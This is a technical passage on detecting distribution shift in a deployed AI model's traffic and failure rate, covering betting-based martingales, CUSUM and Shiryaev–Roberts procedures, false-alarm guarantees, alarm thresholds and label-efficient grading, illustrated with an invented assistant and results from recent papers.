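*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a betting method that learns from past data. Before each new observation, the program estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate the data before and after that time. It then bets that the classifier will score the next observation higher than its average score on a calibration set of old data. A Shiryaev–Roberts sum accumulates the winnings. The bets stay fair despite the learning because the program fixes each one before the observation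 arrives.

One version trains the classifier on embeddings. Another has a language model propose yes/no questions about the texts, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance, and trains the classifier on the answers. In a test with restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions detected the change faster than every detector except one that was given the true difference in embeddings, which was only slightly faster. A fixed detector that measured similarity to a text about ambiance was slow, even though its designers knew the topic. This suggests that counting topic labels works better than measuring similarity to a description of the topic.

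Zhou and colleagues also monitored notes that AI software drafts for doctors at UCSF, before and after a known software update. The update changed the structure and length of the notes, and embeddings detected this broad change faster than questions did. In all their experiments, a combination of the two was the fastest or nearly the fastest.

A change from 52% to 88% is much easier to detect than one from 0.5% to 2%. Their calibration sets held only 30 items. They found this was enough to control false alarms, but they prove control only in the limit of large sets. Thirty would be far too few for a rare topic. A sample of 30 prompts from the invented assistant's tested mix has an 86% chance of including no medication questions. A gambler who bets on medication would then win on every medication question and never lose. At the largest stake their theorem allows, the gambler's total would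 pass $100 million after about 6,000 prompts, even with no drift.

### Conformal test martingales

A *conformal test martingale* is a running bet against the hypothesis that new data resemble old data. It doesn't need to know the distribution of the old data, because it uses only the rank of each new prompt among the earlier ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard construction, which in the invented example works as follows:

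1. **Score the prompt.** The developer fixes a scoring rule in advance, for example the similarity of each prompt to the center of the medication cluster.
2. **Compute a p-value.** This is the fraction of all prompts so far, including the new one, that score higher than the new prompt, with ties broken at random. If 299 of 9,999 earlier prompts score higher, the p-value is about 0.03.
3. **Place a bet.** A simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where the gambler chooses ε before seeing p. With ε = −1, which bets on small p-values, a p-value of 0.03 multiplies the money by 1.47.
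4. **Multiply the results.** If the next two p-values are 0.10 and 0.80, the factors are 1.40 and 0.70. A gambler who started with $1 now has 1.47 × 1.40 × 0.70 = $1.44.
5. **Raise an alarm when the money reaches 1/α.** For α = 5%, this is $20.

If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The factor in step 3 then averages to 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts. This is because a gambler who stops at $20 still has at most $1 on average, so they can reach $20 at most one time in 20.

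The choice of bet determines how fast the money grows after a change. Suppose all medication questions score higher than all other prompts, so in the tested mix they get the lowest 0.5% of p-values. A bet that pays 4 for those p-values and 0.985 for the rest is fair and reproduces the likelihood ratios from CUSUM. The simple bet in step 3 would take nearly 40 times as long to grow the money by the same factor, even with the best ε, because medication questions barely change the average p-value.

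Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing a prompt to a score can lower the divergence between old and new data but never raise it, and a lower divergence means a longer delay in detecting the change. Since the best score depends on the unknown change, their method estimates from recent p-values which ranks have become more common. It also spreads the gambler's money over a large family of bets.

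Weekly cycles violate exchangeability, so a gambler who learns to bet on coding prompts during the week and against them at weekends could make money without any lasting drift. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to tolerate mild changes, using weighted p-values and outcome labels.

### Reusing the reference sample

In the standard version, every live prompt joins the pool for later comparisons, like the growing reference discussed earlier. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, note that this contaminates the pool most when the change comes early. If medication made up 2% of the invented assistant's traffic from launch day, the first day's million prompts would far outnumber the 30,000 tests, and medication would already make up almost 2% of the pool.

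A fixed reference sample avoids this but creates a different problem. If the tests happen to contain slightly too few medication questions, live medication questions will look slightly too common every day, and the gambler can profit from this error indefinitely. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method that makes a deduction on every bet to allow for possible error in the reference sample. The deduction is proportional to the width of a confidence band around the reference distribution.

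With 30,000 reference prompts, a standard 95% band has a half-width of 0.0078. If medication questions have the highest scores, their rise to 2% of prompts moves the average rank by only 0.0075 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tax then exceeds the expected gain, so no constant bet in this scheme would make money. The method is better suited to changes that affect most inputs, such as a blurred camera lens, than to the growth of one small topic.

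Kuang and Xia avoid the tax by calculating the exact probability of each rank. With n reference prompts, there are n + 1 possible ranks. If nothing has changed, the probability that live prompt number t has rank j is

(1 + number of earlier live prompts with rank j) / (n + t)

For the invented assistant, this method puts the probability that the next prompt concerns medication at roughly (150 + live medication questions so far) / (30,000 + live prompts so far). Bets against this prediction are exactly fair without a tax. Kuang and Xia's version for shifts in one direction reached 80% detection sooner than the taxed method in every simulated setting they took from an earlier paper on that method.

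But their prediction also moves toward the live share, reaching 1.25% after 30,000 prompts with medication at 2%. Kuang and Xia prove that with a fixed reference sample, every method that works for all distributions has limited power. For example, if medication's true share had always been 0.6%, a test sample would still contain 150 or fewer medication questions about 1% of the time. A developer who allows only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm therefore cannot reliably tell whether the share rose from 0.5% to 0.6% or the test sample happened to contain too few medication questions, even with unlimited live traffic.

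This difficulty matters less for the pre-release bound because the limit based on test counts holds those counts fixed. A CUSUM can therefore use 0.5% as the old share even if the tests underrepresented medication by chance.

### Two guarantees about false alarms

A long average run length and a small probability of ever raising a false alarm are different guarantees. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain that no procedure can have both a finite average run length and a false-alarm probability below one. Any chance that a false alarm never comes makes the average infinite.

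A detector can also have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. One that raises a false alarm on the first prompt half the time, and otherwise runs for 200 million prompts, has an average run length of about 100 million. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that procedures like Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM, with a guaranteed average run length of b, have a probability of at most t/b of raising a false alarm within the first t observations. For the invented assistant, that is at most 1% on the first day and 10% in the first ten days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) likewise adds limits at fixed times to the requirement of a long average run length.

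With a limit on the probability of any false alarm ever, the delay has to grow over time. If the detector allowed the same small risk every day, a false alarm would eventually be certain. To keep the total risk below 5% forever, it must allow less and less risk per prompt, so it needs more evidence the later a change comes. Liu and colleagues prove that for any large t, some change between t and 2t prompts after launch has an expected delay of order at least

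ln(t/α) / (Kullback–Leibler divergence)

This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give one method whose delay grows at this logarithmic rate, with the best possible constant, and another that matches the earlier formula for a required average run length. Both methods work without knowing either distribution. Both results are approximations for late changes, when the detector has already seen plenty of data from before the change.

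The table applies the two formulas to a rise in medication from 0.5% to 2%.

| Time from launch to change | Delay with average run length of 100 million | Delay with 5% chance of any false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,400 prompts | 1,300 prompts |
| 1 year | 1,400 prompts | 1,800 prompts |
| 10 years | 1,400 prompts | 1,900 prompts |

The stricter guarantee delays detection by only a few hundred prompts here, less than a minute of traffic. With an average run length of 100 days, the developer should expect up to three or four false alarms a year, and more if they monitor many topics. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only leads to another round of tests. If an alarm takes the assistant offline, the stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, is more suitable.

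### Restarting the bets

The delay can be logarithmic only if the gambler doesn't lose too much money before the change. Suppose a single gambler bets from launch day that medication prompts have risen to 2%, and the rise comes after 100 days. Before the rise, the logarithm of the gambler's money falls by an average of 0.0082 per prompt. Afterwards it grows by an average of 0.0128 per prompt, so winning back the losses takes another 64 days. The delay is therefore proportional to the time between launch and the change.

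Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that ordinary conformal test martingales can have the same problem. Spreading the money over several bets does not fix it, because before the change most of the money ends up in the bet that has lost least, which may be the wrong one after the change. They show that this can also make the delay of conformal versions of CUSUM grow with the square root of the average run length rather than its logarithm. For an average run length of 100 million prompts, the square root is 10,000 and the natural logarithm is about 18.

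The remedy is to divide the initial $1 among many gamblers, who keep their shares in cash until their starting times. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing on earlier prompts. Because the shares add up to $1, the combined game is still fair and Ville's inequality applies. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead gives each new gambler a new dollar, so the total grows even without drift and eventually causes a false alarm.

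The shares should shrink slowly so that gamblers who start late have enough money. Liu and colleagues make the share of the gambler who starts at observation s roughly proportional to 1/(s × (ln s)²), which shrinks almost as slowly as possible while keeping the total at $1. For a change after one year, these shares would raise the delay in the table from 1,800 to about 2,300 prompts.

In their experiments, restarting reduced the delay in detecting late changes. In one simulation, the average of the data shifted by one standard deviation. The older method took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate shift but 216 when the shift came after 4,000 observations. Across their simulations of sudden and gradual shifts, the restarted method's delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the period before the shift became about 2.7 times as long. They also monitored an image classifier's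 uncertainty as its inputs changed from ordinary photographs to corrupted ones. After 8,000 ordinary photographs, the restarted method needed 51 corrupted images to detect the change, and the older one needed 245. In simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, restarting shortened the delay by a factor of up to about 350.

Restarting helps less when the change comes early. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the methods performed similarly when the shift was immediate. In the photograph experiment, the older method did better when the change came after 125 images, because its warm-up period kept it from losing money on early bets.

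Computing time can also be a problem. The restarted method of Liu and colleagues learns its bets, and its running time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations. They report timings for up to 12,000 observations, and the invented assistant receives that many prompts in about 17 minutes. The developer could treat each hour's prompts as one observation, which would give 8,760 observations a year but could delay detection by up to another hour.

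If the developer fixes the topic and the new share in advance, restarting takes a single line of arithmetic per prompt:

Sₙ = (Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ) × (likelihood ratio of prompt n), starting from S₀ = 0

where wₙ is the share of the dollar set aside for the gambler who starts at prompt n. The alarm sounds when S reaches 20, for a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm. Setting every wₙ to 1 and the alarm level to 100 million gives Shiryaev–Roberts again.

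## Setting the alarm level

A monitoring program runs for years and covers many topics, so the developer has to choose alarm levels for the program as a whole. Levels that are too low cause false alarms, which take up investigators' time, and Singh warns that engineers may start to ignore alerts or switch them off. If the levels are too high, failures build up before anyone notices the drift.

### Repeating a one-off test

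Suppose the developer compares each week's traffic with the reference sample and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing each of 50 topics separately at the same 5% risk would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year.

Weekly comparisons that share a reference sample are not quite independent, because a chance error in the sample affects all of them. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, but their expected number stays the same.

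Testing a sample repeatedly as it grows also raises the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of up to 1,000 zeros and ones and recomputed a standard lower confidence limit on the average as the data came in. At any one sample size, the limit was wrong in about 10% of sequences, as intended, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. For a limit based on betting, like the martingales described earlier, that share never exceeded 10%.

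The developer could instead divide a fixed total false-alarm risk, such as 5%, among all future tests. If each weekly test gets half the risk of the one before, the test in week 52 has a false-alarm risk of about 1 in 10^17, so it could hardly ever raise an alarm. If the risk shrinks with the square of the week number, the risk in week 52 is about 1 in 89,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried both divisions and found that the betting limit was tighter at every sample size they considered.

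### False alarms in simulated monitoring

Singh measured how often common detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Each simulated run lasted 30 days and compared one batch of census records a day with a fixed reference. The table gives the number of days with a false alarm per run, averaged over five runs. The threshold for PSI was 0.2, a common choice.

| Records per day | PSI | Classifier | Separate test per column | MMD |
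|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Chance explains the PSI result for the smallest batches. With ten bins and 50 records, PSI averages about 0.18 without any drift, barely below the threshold of 0.2. With 150 records the average is 0.06, which makes 12 days of alarms harder to explain by chance. Columns with many rare categories, such as country of origin, may have caused them.

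With default settings, MMD missed nearly all the real drift in this study, so its low false-alarm numbers are not a reason to choose it. For the largest shift, PSI detected 84% of drift days, slightly fewer than the separate tests per column, and raised eight times as many false alarms as those tests did.

We can learn little about text from census records in which only one column drifts. Singh also drew the drift-free batches from the reference data, so they lack the weekly cycles and bursts of real traffic, and the table shows only the false alarms caused by sampling noise. The study also doesn't show how much correcting for multiple tests helps. Singh reports that a correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables give identical counts with and without one, perhaps because the software already applied it.

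Tests on production data can go wrong for other reasons. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* divided a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol into 50 consecutive windows and added artificial drift to some of them. With default thresholds, three of the five detectors raised alarms in 98% to 100% of the windows without added drift. In the test that compared columns separately, these alarms came mainly from columns of identification numbers, which differed between the reference rows and every window. That difference was more than three times as large as the one the added drift produced, so a stricter significance level would not have solved the problem.

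A fast version of MMD did much better once the researchers set its threshold from drift-free windows. It raised false alarms in 3.2% of windows and detected 80% of the windows with strong drift, but it detected none when the drift altered less than 0.6% of rows. The researchers set the threshold from only 29 windows, which are too few to show how often rare false alarms will happen, and they reused some of those windows to measure the false-alarm rate.

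### The cost of covering 50 topics

Suppose the invented assistant's developer splits its four topics into 50 and keeps medication questions as one topic. If each topic's monitor has an average run length of 100 million prompts, the 50 together will raise a false alarm about every two days. To return to one false alarm per 100 days, the developer has to make each monitor's average run length 50 times longer, which adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9 to the CUSUM threshold of 18.4. By the delay formula, detecting a rise in medication questions to 2% then takes about 300 more prompts, or less than half a minute of traffic.

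Topic shares add up to 100%, so they are not independent. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this kind of correction still works as long as each monitor's bets stay fair given the history of all the topics. They also study a rule that lowers the threshold when several topics change together. If a popular new app pushed up five topics at once, the rule would raise the alarm about 125 prompts sooner, which is too small a gain to matter here.

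They also show that a developer cannot promise that at most 5% of alarms will be false. If traffic never drifts, every alarm is false, and a monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise one. But the developer can limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period. To keep that chance below 5% across all 50 topics for a year, their method sets the Shiryaev–Roberts alarm level at 50 × 365 million / 0.05. The natural logarithm of this level is 26.6, so detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,100 prompts, compared with 1,400 for a single topic with an average run length of 100 days.

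### Small changes and dependent prompts

The extra 3.9 adds this little delay only when each prompt provides a lot of evidence. The next table shows the delay it adds for other changes. The last row uses the earlier example of poisoning emergencies, which make up 0.01% of the tested mix.

| Change in share | Extra prompts | Labeling a million a day | Labeling 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication, 0.5% to 2% | 300 | 26 seconds | 44 minutes |
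| Medication, 0.5% to 1% | 2,000 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Medication, 0.5% to 0.6% | 41,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |
| Poisoning, 0.01% to 0.02% | 101,000 | 2.4 hours | 10 days |

The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. A developer who labels only a small sample and sets a cautious alarm level will therefore wait a long time to detect changes in rare topics, which are often the dangerous ones.

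Dependence between observations lengthens the delay further. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) studies a chart that monitors the ratio of two measurements, set to average 200 samples between false alarms. In one noisy setting, the chart needed about 14 samples to detect a 5% shift when the correlation between successive values was 0.1, but 68 when it was 0.7. With much less noise, it detected the same shift in the first sample at both correlations, so dependence matters most when the change is small compared with the noise.

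With the earlier design effect of 3.7 and 10,000 labeled prompts a day, the extra delay for poisoning emergencies would grow from ten days to more than five weeks.

### Real changes that are too small to matter

With a million labeled prompts a day, most alarms will probably reflect real changes in traffic. In the tested mix, about 5,000 of these prompts concern medication, and chance typically moves the daily count by about 70. A daily test that allows one false alarm in 10,000 days would trigger at about 5,260 medication prompts, a share ratio of only 1.05. If the ratio stays there, traffic has changed, but the failure rate can be at most 1.05 in 10,000, well within the promised 2 in 10,000.

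A stricter test hardly helps. Allowing one false alarm in a million days raises the alarm point only to a ratio of 1.07.

Small changes also happen constantly. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analyzed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Over the year, chat requests became more common and text-completion requests less common, while daily and weekly cycles continued.

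### Testing for more than a tolerated amount of drift

The remedy is to test whether traffic has changed by more than a tolerated amount, rather than whether it has changed at all. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this for the failure rate, with a test that raises an alarm only when the rate has risen by more than a set amount or percentage. Their test needs graded outputs. Because the room for drift is also a ratio, a developer can apply the percentage version to topic shares instead, which requires no grading.

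Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, gives a way to build such a test. The gambler bets on a change that clearly calls for action, at odds that are fair at the edge of the tolerated range. Choi's method concerns predictions of outcomes from inputs, but the same idea works for counts of prompts. Suppose the developer tolerates a medication share of up to 0.7% and wants to act at 1%. Then

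medication question: multiply the money by 0.01/0.007 = 1.43

any other prompt: multiply the money by 0.99/0.993 = 0.997

If medication's true share is 0.7%, the average multiplier is 1. If the share is lower, the average multiplier is below 1, so the gambler loses money on average. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds for every share up to 0.7%, even if the share changes within that range.

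The logarithm of the money starts to climb, on average, when the share passes 0.84%. Between 0.7% and 0.84% it still tends to fall, but the guarantee no longer applies. Choi's simulations show a similar middle range. With 200 observations and a 5% error limit, the test raised an alarm in 4% of runs when the change was exactly at the tolerated edge, 27% when the change was a third of the way from there to the action point, 83% when it was two thirds of the way, and nearly all runs when it was at the action point.

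The tolerance slows detection. With the threshold of 18.4, detecting a jump to 1% takes about 32,000 prompts instead of 9,500, which is still less than an hour of full traffic. If medication questions grow steadily to 2% over six months, the alarm sounds about three weeks before they reach 1%, compared with six weeks for the earlier CUSUM. In return, a lasting rise to 0.7% would trigger the new alarm on average at most about once in 100 days of full traffic, whereas the earlier CUSUM would sound within hours. A lasting rise to 0.8%, which the bound can also absorb, would still trigger the new alarm after about four days.

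The developer should set the tolerated share below 1%, the level at which the share ratio reaches its limit of 2. If it were set at 1%, the test would raise an alarm only after strong evidence that the share had passed 1%, and by then the promise might already be broken.

### Weekly cycles and large customers

A traffic cycle that stays within the tolerated range needs no special treatment. For example, if coding rises to 44% of traffic every weekday and the developer tolerates up to 56%, the guarantee still holds. If a cycle goes outside the range and the guarantee covers a weekly average, the developer can either measure traffic over whole weeks or set a separate tolerated share for each day.

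Attributes other than topic can also have strong daily cycles. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that the average input length for one model varied by a factor of 1.63 within a day. An hourly monitor of prompt length should therefore compare prompts with earlier ones from the same time of day.

Large customers are harder to deal with. For one of Alibaba's models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and Xiang and colleagues traced most bursts and shifts to a few of the largest clients. Nixon and colleagues found that most models got most of their traffic from relatively few users.

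Suppose a hospital group connects its software to the invented assistant and sends 5,000 medication questions in one day, doubling medication's share of that day's prompts to about 1%. The change is real, and those prompts count towards the failure rate, but it is very different from thousands of people starting to ask about their medicines.

The developer can tell these cases apart by keeping two counts for each topic, one of all prompts and one capped at, say, five prompts per customer per day. If only the full count rises, a few customers are responsible, and the developer can ask them what has changed. If both rise, the change is broader. The cap also prevents a single script from triggering an alarm on the capped count.

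### Weighing needless re-evaluations against failures

The average run length has so far been an arbitrary choice. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a rule from the statistician Albert Shiryaev that minimizes the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. The constant expresses how much a unit of delay costs compared with a false alarm. For a program that runs for years, the developer can use a yearly version:

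yearly cost = R × (false alarms per year) + h × x × (delay in days)

Here R is the number of failures that would be as costly as one needless re-evaluation, h is the number of harmful changes expected per year, and x is the number of extra failures per day after such a change. Since the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, the cost is lowest when

average run length in days = 365 × R × (evidence per day) / (h × x)

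The evidence per day is the number of labeled prompts times the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose the developer labels 10,000 prompts a day and expects prompts about medication to jump to 1% of traffic once a year. In the worst case, the jump raises the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, which means 100 extra failures a day. The evidence grows by 10,000 × 0.00194 = 19.4 per day. If a needless re-evaluation is as bad as 20 failures, the best average run length is 365 × 20 × 19.4 / 100, or about 1,400 days. The table compares this with other choices.

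| Average run length | False alarms per year | Extra failures before the alarm | Yearly cost, in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 65 | 308 |
| 1 year | 1 | 78 | 98 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 85 | 90 |
| 40 years | 0.025 | 97 | 97 |

The combined loss from failures and needless re-evaluations is almost the same for any run length between 1 and 40 years, so the developer needs only rough guesses for R and h. A run length of one month is much worse, because each year it prevents 20 failures but triggers 12 needless re-evaluations.

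Failures also continue after the alarm. If testing and fixing the model takes a week, another 700 failures happen in that time, far more than any choice of threshold could prevent. A developer who wants to reduce the total should first look for ways to respond faster.

The rule treats every day of delay as equally harmful. But if people are sharing a new jailbreak, failures may double every few days. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for harm that grows exponentially with the delay. It adds a small constant to every score, so the sum climbs faster after a change.

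### A warning and a mandatory re-evaluation

A single alarm level has to be sensitive enough to give early notice and strict enough to justify an expensive round of tests. Two levels separate these tasks. For the invented assistant, they could be:

- **Warning:** the tolerance test above reaches its threshold, which is 22.3 after the correction for 50 topics. Someone has to find the cause and start preparing tests.
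- **Mandatory re-evaluation:** a topic's share over the last seven days reaches twice its tested share. Nobody may waive the tests, however harmless the cause seems.

The mandatory level needs no correction for repeated testing when the developer labels all traffic. Seven days contain about 35,000 medication questions, and that count typically varies by about 0.5% by chance. Even with a design effect of 31, it varies by only about 3%, so it will practically never double by chance.

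The next table shows when each level would respond to four changes in medication questions, if the developer labels a million prompts a day.

| Change | Warning | Mandatory re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to 2% | After 8 minutes | After 2.3 days |
| Jump to 0.9% | After 2.5 hours | Never |
| Jump to 1% for a single day | Within an hour | Never |
| Steady growth to 2% over six months | After about ten weeks | After just over three months |

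The seven-day average responds slowly to the jump to 2%, so in the worst case the model produces about 700 extra failures before the average reaches 1%. The developer can cut this to about 300 by requiring re-evaluation whenever a warning stays unexplained for a day. The explanation should be a cause that someone can check, such as a particular customer's new software, because staff busy with the next release have a reason to dismiss warnings as noise.

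## Grading live outputs to tell harmful drift from harmless

A monitor that compares only prompts also responds to harmless drift, so Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on failures instead.

Their image experiments show that how visible a change is can be a poor predictor of harm. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on altered ones, with an alarm set to go off if the error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause such a rise. Moving the digits within the image did, although this is arguably the mildest change to the human eye. When they added three levels of fog to photographs, only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A test that compared only the images would probably have raised an alarm for most of these changes.

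### Tracking the failure rate

For the invented assistant, Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure works on a random sample of graded live outputs. It has three steps:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the old failure rate. For the assistant, this is the pre-release bound of 1 in 10,000.
2. After each newly graded output, update a lower confidence bound on the live failure rate. This bound has to hold at all times at once, so that the developer can check it as often as they like.
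3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the developer can also compare the lower bound with a fixed limit, such as the promised 2 in 10,000.

One way to compute the lower bound is by betting. Suppose a gambler bets that the failure rate is 4 in 10,000, at odds that are fair if it is 2 in 10,000. Each failure doubles the gambler's money, and each acceptable output multiplies it by 0.9998. After 50,000 graded outputs with 20 failures, $1 has become about $48. This is above the $20 alarm level for a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the developer can conclude that the rate exceeds 2 in 10,000.

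When traffic keeps drifting, the guarantee applies to the average failure rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few failures can hide a later rise. If the assistant's rate is 0.5 in 10,000 for 100 days and then jumps to 4 in 10,000, the average takes another 75 days to pass 2 in 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time step, much as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does. This guarantees a minimum average run length, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of observations.

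*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the risk at each moment instead of the average. The paper acknowledges that its safety assurances are limited because it assumes little about future shifts. Any monitor of this kind detects harm only after some has happened.

### The cost of rare failures

The next table applies the earlier CUSUM formula, with its threshold of 18.4, to prompts and to outputs, assuming the grader makes no mistakes.

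| Change | What the developer checks | Number needed | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication share, 0.5% to 2% | Prompts | 1,400 | 3.5 hours |
| Failure rate, 1 to 4 in 10,000 | Outputs | 72,000 | 1 week |
| Failure rate, 0.5 to 2 in 10,000 | Outputs | 145,000 | 2 weeks |
| Failure rate, 1 to 2 in 10,000 | Outputs | 480,000 | 7 weeks |

The first two changes are both fourfold, and in both cases the alarm comes after about 29 relevant events, which are medication questions in one case and failures in the other. But after the change, failures are 50 times rarer than medication questions, so the developer has to check 50 times as many outputs as prompts.

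Published experiments have needed samples on this scale. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), distinguishing a model's failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand graded runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that it takes around a million samples to measure a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas had a much easier task because they looked for rises of 5 to 10 percentage points, at least 500 times the assistant's pre-release bound.

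### Predicting errors instead of grading them

One way to avoid grading is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to such predictions. They count how many live inputs have a predicted error above a cutoff, rather than relying on the predicted sizes themselves. They use labeled data to choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones, with at most a fifth of the flagged inputs having small errors.

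They tested this on thousands of artificial shifts in four tables of data, including house prices and bicycle rentals. The error predictors were weak, explaining 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they instead put the predicted errors into the original test, it detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

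Natural shifts were harder to detect. Income classifiers were trained on 2014 census data from each US state and applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts with very few false alarms, while the direct version detected 1%.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that the share of inputs wrongly flagged does not rise after launch. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their data, but the violation would be large for the invented assistant. The obvious inputs to flag are medication questions, but if the model fails on 1 in 100 of them, 99% of the flags are wrong. When medication questions grow from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, the share of prompts wrongly flagged also quadruples. An error predictor for such rare failures therefore in effect monitors prompts, and it has the same trouble as other prompt monitors in telling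 harmful drift from harmless drift. It would also be hard to train, because the assistant's 30,000 tests contain no failures.

### Correcting automatic grades with a few true ones

Automatic grades are cheap but can be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct the bias with a small sample that also has true labels:

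estimated failure rate = automatic rate in large sample + (true rate − automatic rate in small sample)

Suppose an automatic grader fails 12% of a large sample of outputs. In a small sample, it fails 11% and human graders fail 8%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (8% − 11%) = 9%. This correction removes the automatic grader's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how good that grader is. It does require both samples to be drawn at random from the same traffic. The method also uses past data to set the weight given to the automatic grades.

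In the experiments, each time step provided one input with a true label and 15 without. One task was classifying increasingly noisy images. In the other, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200.

| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Question answering | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

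The automatic labels shortened the delay by 20% for images and 12% for question answering. With GPT-4.1 supplying the labels, the question-answering alarm came at about step 450, which cut the delay by a third. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm in the image test. These reductions are useful, but failures were common in both tests, and both allowed a total false-alarm risk of up to 25%, so the results provide little evidence about failures as rare as the assistant's.

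When failures are rare, how much human grading an automatic grader saves depends mostly on how often it flags acceptable outputs. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is a failure and there are 15 automatic grades for every human one, even the best weighting lowers the variance of the failure-rate estimate by only about 7%. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 acceptable outputs, the variance would fall by three quarters, as if the developer had four times as many human grades.

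### Grading the topics that grew

The developer can also grade more outputs in topics where failures seem likely, and then weight the results by each topic's share of traffic. After medication questions have risen to 2%, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 200 answers about medication. If the model fails on 1 in 100 of these, the developer expects to find two failures. If the developer grades 5,000 medication answers and 5,000 others, they expect to find 50. The estimate is then

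0.02 × failure rate in medication answers + 0.98 × failure rate in other answers

This estimate is unbiased wherever the failures occur, but it is precise only if most of them concern medication. A single failure among the 5,000 other answers would raise it by 0.98/5,000, or about 2 in 10,000, which is as large as the assistant's entire promised failure rate.

Pinterest uses this kind of weighting to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of entering the daily sample depends on its views and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Dividing each sampled item's contribution by that chance removes the bias from uneven sampling. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations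 as samples based on views alone.

Relying too heavily on the risk score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score raised the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. An outdated score also widened the interval but did not bias the estimate.

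Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, choose which cases to label by combining risk scores with fixed quotas for each group of cases. On an Amazon dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, an estimate from 500 labels chosen this way had about a sixth of the squared error of one from a random sample. Risk scores alone gave about a quarter, and quotas alone about two fifths. With 2,500 labels, risk scores alone did slightly better than the combination, but on a small breast cancer dataset they did slightly worse than random sampling.

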